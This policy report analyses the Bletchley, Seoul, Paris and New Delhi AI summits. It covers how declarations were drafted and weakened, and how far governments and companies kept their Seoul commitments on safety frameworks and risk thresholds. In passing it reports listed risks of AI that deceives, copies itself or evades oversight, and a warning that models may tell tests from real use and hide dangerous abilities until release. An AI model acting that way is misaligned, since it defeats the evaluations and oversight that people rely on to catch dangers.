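India chose "impact" as its theme and organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, which included skills, science and energy efficiency. The slogan was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have used it, and liked it for that reason. The theme offered poorer countries access to a technology they feared missing out on, and it offered India investment. India expected more than $200 billion over two years, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy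 and robust AI'* (2026).

The American delegation also promoted exports of American AI. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, announced finance from several US agencies for developing countries that import American AI, and a corps of technical volunteers to help them use it. He called the summits' move from safety to action to impact "clearly a positive development", but wondered whether the changes were much more than "cosmetic".

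Catastrophic risk, the subject Britain had started with, became a marginal topic at the Paris summit. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, dismissed such risks as "science fiction" shortly beforehand, according to *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, criticised the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that organisations wanting to present work on security threats hastily booked hotels around the city, and that the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute.

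Some of the roughly 100 side events in Paris still dealt with loss of human control. A year later in New Delhi, Yoshua Bengio presented the next safety report, and Sam Altman told the audience that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. But governments had stopped addressing these subjects in the texts they signed.

### How a declaration gets written

The host usually writes the first draft, which gives it an advantage because other governments then focus more on changing the sentences they dislike than on adding what is missing.

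Some hosts consult widely in advance. Before the Paris summit, France and India ran a working group on AI governance for seven months. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations as participants. Its members looked for points of consensus and tried to map the whole field, from technical standards to ethics guidelines.

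Ministries at home then read each draft the sherpas exchange. EU governments, for example, received the New Delhi draft through a working party on telecommunications. Texts tend to shrink at this stage. A week before the leaders met in Paris, *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the drafters were cutting back the language on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance.

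The working group's map shows how little can survive. On 7 February the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gave member states a version in which the signatories "have worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. In the published statement they only "take notes" of discussions elsewhere. (A draft dated 30 January, which Transformer obtained, already had the weaker wording. Either the EU circulated an older version or somebody put the sentence back for a few days.)

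The drafters had mostly finished before the summits began, and none of the leaders who went to Paris or New Delhi seems to have changed a line. The Paris statement is almost word for word the draft of 30 January. The New Delhi draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) dates from 10 February, and the final version differs only in a few grammar and spelling corrections and the list of names.

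A government that still objects at this point can ask the host to reopen the text, which will annoy everyone who has already agreed to it, or it can decline to sign. The host can still publish the declaration, because it needs no minimum number of signatures. Governments can also sign some of a summit's documents and not others, as Britain did in Paris when it refused the main statement but signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

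Wording weakens as the list of signatories grows because the most reluctant government sets the limit. Suppose five governments rate the strongest text they could accept on a scale from 0 to 10, and their answers are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The average is 5.4, but a text that all five will sign can be no stronger than 2. If the most reluctant government abstains, the limit rises to 4. Adding a sixth government can lower the limit or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. The further apart the governments are, the further the final text falls below what most of them would have accepted.

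Drafters often keep a disputed subject and soften what governments promise to do about it. They replace "we will" with "we plan to" or "we take note of", or they let each country decide when the promise applies. The Bletchley Declaration contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and twice allows for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

### The four texts compared

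The table compares the official texts, using copies published by the UK government, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Prime Minister of Canada, and the Embassy of India in Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation; "catastrophic" harm | Leaders: a "broad range of risks". Ministers: chemical and biological weapons, deception, AI that copies itself or evades oversight | Threats to information integrity; also digital divides, market concentration and energy use | "Potential security aspects"; demands on energy and natural resources |
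| Actions promised | Identify shared risks; develop national policies; support a research network | Leaders: support safety institutes and link them. Ministers: identify thresholds for severe risk; share test data | A public-interest AI platform; observatories for energy and jobs; a UN dialogue and scientific panel | None specific; governments "take note" of voluntary charters, platforms and guides |
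| Deadlines | Meet again in 2024 | Ministers: proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Monitoring of signatories | None | None, though leaders intend to "report progress" on safety science | None; the observatories study AI's effects | None |

The Bletchley declaration's main achievement was getting governments, including the United States and China, to agree that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Their commitments to act on this risk were much weaker, since each country would build its own "respective" policies, and only the promise to meet again had a date.

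The Seoul ministers got furthest. They described specific things that a dangerous model might do, such as helping terrorists to make a biological weapon or replicating itself without human permission. They also made the most specific promise about frontier risk in any of the four main texts, which was that they "plan to collaborate" with companies and others to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before Paris. They hedged this so heavily that a government could do almost nothing and still claim to have kept the promise.

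The leaders' declaration in Seoul is vaguer than the ministers' statement of the following day. It names no particular danger and sets no deadline. The ministers' statement is firmer even though it had more than twice as many signatories. This counts against the idea that a host needs leaders to get specifics. It also limits the arithmetic above, which assumes that every host pushes the text as far as the most reluctant signatory will allow. However, China signed neither document.

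The Paris text dropped the thresholds, as Transformer pointed out when it published the draft. Most of the subjects were new. The signatories had discussed AI's energy use, which no earlier summit had done. A smaller group of "founding members" launched the platform for public-interest AI, meant to give more countries access to data, computing and technical help. These projects are concrete but have little to do with the dangers that the Bletchley summit was meant to discuss.

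The word "risk", or a compound of it, occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration. The Bletchley text is longer than the others, but not by enough to explain the difference. The New Delhi text also never mentions "safety", but it includes the word "voluntary" ten times.

### The refusal in Paris

On the first day of the Paris summit, The Times reported that the United States had set conditions for the statement. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's account for RUSI, the statement was not to mention existential risk, AI's effects on the environment or the United Nations. The drafters had already left out existential risk, but they kept the other two subjects, putting "the planet" in the title and referring twice to the UN General Assembly.

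JD Vance told the leaders the next day that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry, and that American AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Narendra Modi had just appealed for global efforts to set standards. Macron replied in his closing address that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that people would reject AI if they could not trust it. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

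By the end of the day the statement had its 60 or 61 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain.

Vance's complaint about regulation doesn't quite fit the Paris statement, which regulates nothing and requires no signatory to change its laws. The closest it comes is a promise to promote "coordination in international governance". (Law Gazette quoted a passage about the need for "a strong, inclusive global governance framework", but the signed statement contains no such passage.) Vance was mostly attacking existing European laws. CSIS mentions other objections that match the text better, to its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Before the summit, Transformer predicted that this language would put off the Trump administration. Signing would have put the new administration's name to words it was campaigning against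 at home.

Britain, by contrast, objected to what the declaration left out. A government spokesperson said it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with harder questions about national security. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, said there were areas "that we didn't quite agree with", according to Figueiredo and Hersey (2025). In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, Clark (2025) added that Britain had worked hard to agree a text that balanced opportunity with security, but had not reached agreement on every part. In July another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the original explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

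None of them identified a sentence that Britain wanted to add or remove. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States, but Downing Street said, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest."

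The official account is plausible in part, but it does not explain why Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. The Paris statement does pass over national security, and the version of 7 February even had a footnote limiting it to civil uses of AI. Britain renamed its institute within days to emphasise security, which suggests that the interest was sincere. But the New Delhi Declaration has nothing about global governance and only a vague phrase about "security aspects". If those gaps were reason enough to refuse in Paris, Britain should have refused in New Delhi too, where the difference was that the United States signed.

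Britain has made the same choice as the United States on all four texts. Only one of the four was a refusal, so this is weak evidence that Britain was following the American lead, but it had a clear motive to do so. Washington was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that week, and Britain was trying not to provoke it. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at Britain's safety institute, told Transformer before the summit that if the Americans declined, Britain should "strongly consider" declining too. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. I think the American decision mattered more than the text, though both probably played a part.

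Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey also signed at Bletchley but are missing from the Paris list. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign. However, these four attracted almost no attention, and some may not have got round to signing.

The United States wanted the text to say less about the UN and the planet, while Britain wanted it to say more about security, so a short text on security alone might have satisfied both. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly recommended a separate future process for the security risks of the most advanced models, because it would threaten American policy less than broad rules for the whole of society. But France had little reason to write a text on security alone, because that would have left out the subjects that interested most of its guests.

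### The endorsement in New Delhi

India produced a text that the Trump administration could sign. In Paris, the United States had reportedly ruled out existential risk, the environment and the UN as subjects. The New Delhi Declaration omits existential risk and the UN, and covers the environment only in a paragraph on energy-efficient AI. It does not use the words "governance", "inclusive" or "diversity", and its signatories promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". The text closely fits the American objections, though no published account shows that India drafted it around them.

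The theme suited American policy too. Much of the declaration is about spreading AI to countries that lack it, and Kratsios had come to sell it to them. On the Friday he warned governments against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The United States signed the declaration, which came out the next day and clearly doesn't require any country to give up self-determination. The United States had also signed a separate declaration with India that Friday, favouring an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

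China's reasons for signing are harder to establish. It had already signed in Paris, and the New Delhi text praises open-source applications, which suits China because the Chinese company DeepSeek gives its models away. Refusing would have gained China nothing and made it look less cooperative than the United States.

The declaration offered most of the other governments a little and required nothing in return. It recognises their wish for affordable computing, training and research links, and signing it pleased the host. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Israel and Iran. Governments that far apart can agree only on a text that requires very little of any of them.

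India also tried to increase the number of signatories. On the Friday its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The wording had been stable for more than a week, but the government then held the declaration back for a day to collect more signatures. It published the declaration with 86 countries and two organisations, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development.

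### A first step or a substitute

Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, called the New Delhi text "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American signature as a bad sign, reasoning that if the United States would sign this text after refusing the Paris one, it must be acceptable to the AI industry. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) is more hopeful, concluding from the same signature that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation even while it rejects binding rules and new international bodies.

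Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, was more patient than Kak. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any at all mattered most. He said governments should build on them until they had binding laws. The British government had described its own declaration similarly in 2023, when it told Parliament that the Bletchley summit had produced an "initial" understanding.

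If general texts are first steps, later ones should be firmer, and this happened once. Bletchley's broad statement about catastrophic harm led within seven months to the Seoul ministers' list of dangerous capabilities and their deadline for thresholds. When the deadline arrived, the Paris signatories noted the earlier commitments but did not mention the thresholds. New Delhi's signatories did not refer to the earlier summits. A general text can evidently lead to a firmer one, but it gives the next host no reason to continue the work.

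A stronger New Delhi text would probably have lost the signatures of the United States and perhaps China, the two that matter most. Kak's objection is strongest if governments would have done more without a declaration to point to, and nobody has shown that they would have. There is some evidence that weak declarations put the summits themselves at risk. After Paris, European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits because the meetings had achieved so little. If the summits ended, governments would lose the meetings at which they might agree a better text.

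*From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, suggested that the UN's dialogue should provide measurable indicators and a decision on whether norms will be voluntary, binding or a mixture, both of which New Delhi lacked. These would give a general text some practical use. They would also reopen the question of what each government must do, which the New Delhi drafters avoided.

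### Why governments avoid specific promises

Suppose two governments with leading AI companies consider promising each other not to allow the release of a powerful new model until outside experts have tested it. Testing takes time, so a rival that skips it gets ahead. The table gives invented values for one of the governments.

| | The rival keeps the promise | The rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
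| Keep the promise | 3 | 0 |
| Break the promise | 4 | 1 |

Two rival governments each get 3 points if both keep the promise and 1 point if both break it. But whatever its rival does, each government gets one point more by breaking the promise. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a government that sees its position this way will refuse to sign the promise or sign it without meaning to keep it.

Inspections and penalties can change the result. Let d be the chance that others detect a breach and F the loss to a government that is caught. A government then gains 1 − d × F more by breaking the promise than by keeping it, so it does better to keep it if d × F is greater than 1. If F is 2, the chance of detection has to exceed 50%. Without inspections, d is close to zero, and even a heavy penalty makes little difference. With a voluntary declaration, F is small, so good inspections would not be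 enough either. The four AI declarations provide for neither inspections nor penalties.

Breaches of an AI agreement are hard to detect. A company trains its models on computers inside private buildings, and it can alter a model after the testers have gone. Inspectors who could see enough to be sure might also learn commercial and military secrets. In 2023, American officials were wary even of British experts. Liz Truss's complaint that nobody could expect China to keep its word was really about the difficulty of checking compliance, and Chinese officials could make the same complaint about the United States.

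The calculation depends on what leaders think they stand to lose. Suppose both governments come to believe that untested models could cause a catastrophe at home as well as abroad, which raises the value of both keeping the promise from 3 to 5. Breaking it while the rival keeps it is still worth 4, so a government now prefers to keep the promise if it expects the rival to do so too. If q is the chance that the rival will, keeping the promise is worth 5q and breaking it is worth 4q + (1 − q), so keeping it is better when q is above 50%. The governments then need a way to reassure each other that they will keep the promise, and no longer need to punish each other for breaking it.

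This is why the change of theme matters. A leader who regards catastrophic risk as science fiction is in the first situation, where a specific promise is a handicap. Kratsios described American policy in New Delhi as "a strategy for winning the AI race", and argued that a focus on speculative risks holds back competition and shuts developing countries out. On those assumptions, refusing to make such a promise makes sense. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, told Perrigo that the difficulty is giving countries and companies an incentive to sit at the same table while they compete for power and profit.

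Both calculations are incomplete. Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so one that breaks a promise this year may suffer for it in another negotiation. Companies also lobby against rules. And most of the governments at a summit have no frontier company to restrain. Bhutan, for example, could promise to test every frontier model built on its territory without giving anything up, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence that a promise of this kind restrains companies.

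Some specific promises might still suit both rivals. Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that the United States, China and Britain all have far more computer systems to protect than any criminal group, and that none of them wants such a group to use a powerful model against its power grid or banks. Promising to share methods for preventing this would be a smaller sacrifice for each government than delaying its own models, and a government that broke the promise would gain little. The Seoul ministers' list of severe risks had already begun with weapons in the hands of non-state groups.

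## Checking whether the promises were kept

No court enforces the promises governments and companies make at AI summits, but outsiders can check some of them afterwards. This is easiest when a promise makes clear who will act, what they will do, by what date, and what public evidence will show they have done it. A simple test gives a promise one point for each of these four parts, and half a point for a part that is there but unclear. If a promise scores four points, there is little to argue about, but if it scores only one or two, the signatories can largely decide for themselves whether they kept it.

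After the deadline, each signatory gets +1 for keeping the promise, 0 for keeping part of it and −1 for doing nothing. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group grades governments on the same scale, for example in its *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025). Adding one to the average and dividing by two converts it to a percentage. If half the signatories keep a promise and half ignore it, the average is 0 and the score is 50%.

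### Two promises from Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, AGORA database of AI policy documents, 2024). In such a framework, a company explains which dangers it will test its models for, which results it would consider intolerable, and what it will do if it gets them.

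The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative made their promise about risk thresholds in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The table shows scores for both promises.

| | Companies' promise | Ministers' promise |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Each of 16 named companies (1) | 27 countries and the EU, together with companies, academics and civil society (½) |
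| What | Publish a safety framework (1) | "Plan to collaborate" to identify thresholds (½) |
| By when | The Paris summit, 10 February 2025 (1) | Before the Paris summit (1) |
| Public evidence | The framework itself (1) | None specified (0) |
| Total | 4 | 2 |

The ministers' promise was specific by the standards of the summits' main texts, but it was still only partly checkable, because if no proposals appeared, nobody could tell which government had failed to produce them.

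It also matters which version of a promise one checks. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", which would require them to produce something. The text the ministers signed was much weaker, and a government that sent an official to one workshop could claim to have met it. The signed text is the fairer standard, but people who read only the press release will have expected more.

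### How many companies published a framework

In November 2024 the UK government helped the companies by holding a conference in San Francisco, where developers and researchers discussed how to carry out the commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more companies were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The total eventually reached twenty.

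METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a public list of the safety frameworks that companies have published. Soon after the Paris summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies, although xAI's was only a draft. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had covered AI that runs on its devices, so both count here as having partly kept the promise. Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI and Mistral AI had published nothing and so missed the deadline. Mistral is one of the leading AI companies in France, which hosted the summit.

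We can't tell from the official page what counts as keeping the promise, and stricter standards produce lower scores. Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) checked the sixteen companies against every component of the commitments. Ten fell short on at least one, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The comparison of the two checks below counts an F as doing nothing.

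| Test | Kept | Partly kept | Not kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 10 | 2 | 4 | 69% |
| Fulfilled every component | 6 | 4 | 6 | 50% |

In December 2025, METR still listed six signatories that had missed the deadline as having no framework, besides IBM and Samsung. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted all eight as having broken their promise, including the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Signing evidently put little pressure on companies willing to ignore the deadline.

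Not every framework that did appear resulted from the Seoul summit. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing them in September 2023, even before the Bletchley summit. These early publishers had already done part of what they promised at Seoul. The Seoul summit probably mattered more to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, whose frameworks came later.

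### What the frameworks leave out

The Seoul text also describes what a framework should contain. Its strongest clause commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds. METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories appear on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

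The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI (2025), scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The Seoul commitments did not require companies to meet the standards of those industries, so the scores do not measure how much of its promise each company kept. But unrealistic criteria cannot fully explain the low scores, because a company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

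The weakest areas were fairly basic. Most companies had almost no process for finding dangers they had not already thought of. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without defining them measurably. Plans for dealing with a loss of human control mostly described future research. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits, and most did not mention a senior executive responsible for risk.

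Many frameworks also let the company decide later what it will do. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as important as pausing development. Several companies measure their risks relative to those of competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules. Similar concerns about competitors make governments reluctant to promise anything specific.

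Some companies weakened their frameworks when they revised them. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach, but they must publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues found revisions without a clear justification, which suggests that some companies broke this part of the promise too.

It is harder to establish whether companies follow their safety frameworks than to check the documents themselves, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out. The paper proposes that outside reviewers check compliance, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. Even a company that follows its framework exactly may miss a danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026) warned that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so a dangerous ability might not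 show up until after release.

Legislators have done more than the later summits to follow up on the companies' promise. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give their frameworks to the European AI Office. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with providing a platform for the EU code, so a voluntary promise can help lead to a law. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to keep the framework vague.

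### What happened to the thresholds

Governments did some work on thresholds before the Paris summit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran a public consultation and surveyed experts. It then met with Britain's safety institute and outside specialists to discuss thresholds, but ministers did not negotiate at this meeting. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the meeting as part of the summit, while its *Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes it as a session at a science conference held alongside the summit.

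CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, a paper from a European think tank, had proposed that countries take the first joint steps towards standard thresholds in Paris. It quoted the French organisers' aim of moving from voluntary commitments to "concrete actions". The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and the signatories of the Seoul statement published no joint proposal. Experts were still gathering opinions on the subject in August 2025, six months after the deadline, when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* page listed a new survey.

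On the three-point scale, the ministers deserve a 0, because they took part in work on thresholds but did not produce the proposals they had hoped for. A stricter reading could give them −1, since consultations by the OECD don't count as proposals by 27 governments. The commitment is worded vaguely enough to support either score, and no government has been held to account for either.

### The institutes and the scientific report

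Two other promises went better. One was the leaders' promise in Seoul to link their AI safety institutes, made in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It had no deadline, but the institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The members agreed to work on research, testing, guidance and sharing information. By early 2025, the network included nine countries and the European AI Office. Kenya had joined without having signed the leaders' statement, while Germany and Italy had signed it but had no separate seats.

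The network exists, so this promise gets +1. However, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. Their resources were also very uneven. The British institute had about £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25. Some critics worried that the institutes' close relations with companies could affect their impartiality.

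The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes have also done. The new name still covers testing and may not change the work, but it makes the original promise harder to check, because measuring a model's abilities is a broader task than looking for its dangers. The Future of Life Institute also reported plans for a separate Global South network on safety and evaluation, because the existing network focuses on richer countries.

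The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio has led since Bletchley, has the best record. The ministers in Seoul looked forward to a final version before the Paris summit, and it came out at the end of January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit opened. *International AI Safety Report published*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, describes the 2026 edition as the panel's second full report. Unlike the thresholds, the report had one person in charge and a panel that kept working as the hosts changed.

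Publishing a report on time does not oblige anyone to act on it, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that this one got only a side event. The report may still help governments check whether promises were kept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites METR's and SaferAI's reviews of the company frameworks and a study of companies' earlier promises to the White House. Governments that read it can find out how well the Seoul signatories are keeping their commitments, even if the question is not on any summit's agenda.

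### Why high scores can mislead

The AI summits' mixed results look poor beside those of older summits. For the G7 and G20, the Toronto researchers choose a sample of each summit's promises, score each member on evidence of what it did before the next summit, and average the scores. Long-run compliance averages roughly three-quarters for the G7 and about 70% for the G20.

These averages depend heavily on what leaders promise. Suppose a government makes ten promises, keeps the eight that describe things it was going to do anyway, and ignores the two hard ones. Its average is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6, which converts to 80%. If it adds ten more easy promises the next year and keeps them all, its average rises to (18 − 2)/20, or 0.8, and its score to 90%, even though it has still done nothing about the hard ones.

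The middle of the scale is generous too. A government that takes one small step on every promise scores 0 on each, which converts to 50%. The researchers look for action that matches a promise, so they can give full marks for a policy that would have happened without the summit.

AI summits could score very well on the percentage of promises kept. The only promise with a date in the Bletchley Declaration was to meet again in 2024, and governments kept it. In New Delhi they mostly agreed to "take note" of things, which required no action after signing. Because a host can get a high score by seeking only easy promises, the percentage means little without some account of how difficult they were. The company frameworks got a middling score, but they were arguably worth more than a kept promise to meet again, because at least some signatories would not otherwise have produced them.

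### Nobody's job

Both Seoul promises were due by the Paris summit, so it was the obvious occasion to ask about them. But the organisers left any follow-up on the companies' frameworks out of the programme, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

The summits have no secretariat, or permanent office, to keep records and remind participants what they agreed. Each host assembles a new team, and the people who negotiated the last text may have left. Henry de Zoete, one of Britain's two lead negotiators for Seoul, stopped advising the prime minister in July 2024, less than two months after the summit.

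The countries attending also change from one summit to the next. Ministers from 27 countries promised at Seoul to work on thresholds, but more than 100 countries came to Paris, so most of the governments there had made no such promise. Those that had could avoid the subject without anyone noticing. Because each host chooses the agenda, France could replace thresholds with energy and investment without asking the governments that had made the promise.

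Outsiders can do some of the checking. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, offered in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track past and future summit commitments before the Geneva summit. METR and The Midas Project have shown that outside tracking works for companies, whose frameworks anyone can read. It is harder with governments, which negotiate in private. An outside group also cannot make a minister turn up and explain a missed deadline.

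### Proposals to give the series more structure

Velasco proposed remedies in early 2025 with co-authors including de Zoete, Bengio, Chinese scholars and a Google DeepMind researcher. The co-authors may not all have agreed with every recommendation.

One proposal is for a small team that would stay in place from one summit to the next, alongside staff appointed by each host, rather than a large permanent bureaucracy. The team would keep records and could track commitments. Deciding where to put it is delicate. The OECD, for example, has the expertise, but China is not a member.

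They also proposed dividing each summit into two tracks. The first would cover how to govern the most advanced AI systems, and its members would have to meet published criteria, such as having leading AI companies or strong technical expertise. The suggested list has fifteen countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, plus the EU. The leading companies would take part, perhaps as observers. The second track would be open to many more countries and cover AI's benefits, and the host could choose the topics. Governments would focus their formal declarations on the first track.

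Finally, the previous, current and next hosts would plan together under a multi-year roadmap. If this arrangement had existed in 2024, Britain and South Korea could have pressed France to put the thresholds on its summit's agenda, though France would still have decided what the summit produced.

In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues reviewed what had happened since.

| Proposal in 2025 | Situation in July 2026 |
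|---|---|
| Choose hosts two years ahead | Hosts announced through 2028 |
| Keep a small permanent team | Secretariat still improvised |
| Plan the agenda across several summits | Each host still sets its own |
| Separate advanced AI from broader topics | Still a recommendation |
| Hold technical meetings between summits | Still a recommendation |

Governments had adopted the least demanding proposal, which was to name future hosts. Doing so flatters the countries chosen and takes no power from anyone, whereas each of the other proposals would limit what a host can do. The 2026 review concluded that the informal arrangements were limiting the series' long-term effect on policy.

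### Would more structure keep leaders away?

Leaders who host a summit want it to serve their country's interests. Macron wanted investment for France, and Modi wanted to speak for poorer countries. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules could make hosting less attractive, and that a host's personal enthusiasm helps negotiators get promises from other governments. If the host lost interest, fewer leaders would probably come.

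Leaders already go to plenty of meetings with fixed rules. The G7 and G20 have settled memberships, and the G20's past, present and future hosts work together. Velasco and colleagues suggest that AI summits copy the clear expectation at the G20 and APEC that leaders will attend in person. Regular membership of a small group could give a prime minister a better reason to come than being one of a hundred invitees. The comparison is imperfect, because the G7 and G20 deal with the whole economy and their leaders were in the habit of attending long before AI was on the agenda.

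Checking promises in public makes a summit riskier for leaders whose governments have missed a deadline, and they might send a minister to take the criticism. Others might protect themselves by promising less. The American government told the New Delhi summit that it rejected global governance of AI, and it might treat even a small permanent office as the beginning of it.

Fixed membership would offend the countries left out, and a shared agenda would take away some of the control that hosts value. A small team that keeps a list of promises would do neither, and the host could still choose the slogan and invite the investors. The team could start with the few promises that have a named actor and a deadline, and ask the governments concerned to say in writing before each summit whether they had kept them. Ministers could discuss any awkward answers at an earlier meeting so that leaders would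 not have to.

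## How summits on other technologies drew leaders and commitments

Earlier summits on other technologies had many of the same problems attracting leaders and securing commitments, but one did far better than any AI summit has. In April 2010 Barack Obama brought the presidents of China, Russia and France and the prime ministers of India and Pakistan to Washington to discuss securing nuclear material. The UN's summits on the information society, a series on cyberspace launched by Britain and the recent summits on military AI did less well.

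### Obama's nuclear summits

The Nuclear Security Summits were meant to stop terrorists from building a nuclear bomb. Making highly enriched uranium or plutonium takes a large and expensive industry, which no terrorist group has, but a group that stole enough of either might be able to build a crude bomb. Governments therefore had to guard their existing stocks or get rid of them. In a speech in Prague in April 2009, Obama called for the world to secure all vulnerable material within four years and announced a summit to start the work. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

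The first nuclear security summit drew 47 countries, of which 38 sent a head of state or government, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. The White House's *World Leaders and Heads of Delegation Attending the Nuclear Security Summit* lists 37 by a strict count, including Obama. The 38th may be the crown prince of Abu Dhabi or Indonesia's vice-president. Britain, in the middle of an election campaign, was the only G7 country that did not send its leader.

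Attendance figures for the later summits are less reliable. The Arms Control Association counts "53 heads of state" in Seoul, but 53 is the number of countries that took part. But leaders of large countries kept coming. Firstpost's *PM Modi, Trudeau, David Cameron attend Nuclear Security Summit in Washington* shows all three at the 2016 summit, along with Xi Jinping.

In *Descending From the Summit* (2016), William Tobey, a former official of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, gives Obama himself much of the credit for drawing leaders to the nuclear security summits. He cites Pew surveys in 24 countries, where confidence that the American president would do the right thing in world affairs rose by an average of more than 38 points between 2008 and 2009. Tobey writes that foreign leaders wanted to appear beside Obama, and had to discuss nuclear security to do so.

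Leaders could also use the summits for other business. During the 2016 summit, Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, met the king of Jordan, the presidents of Argentina and Kazakhstan, and Modi in a single day, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2016). DTiNews expected Xi and Obama to discuss North Korea and the South China Sea.

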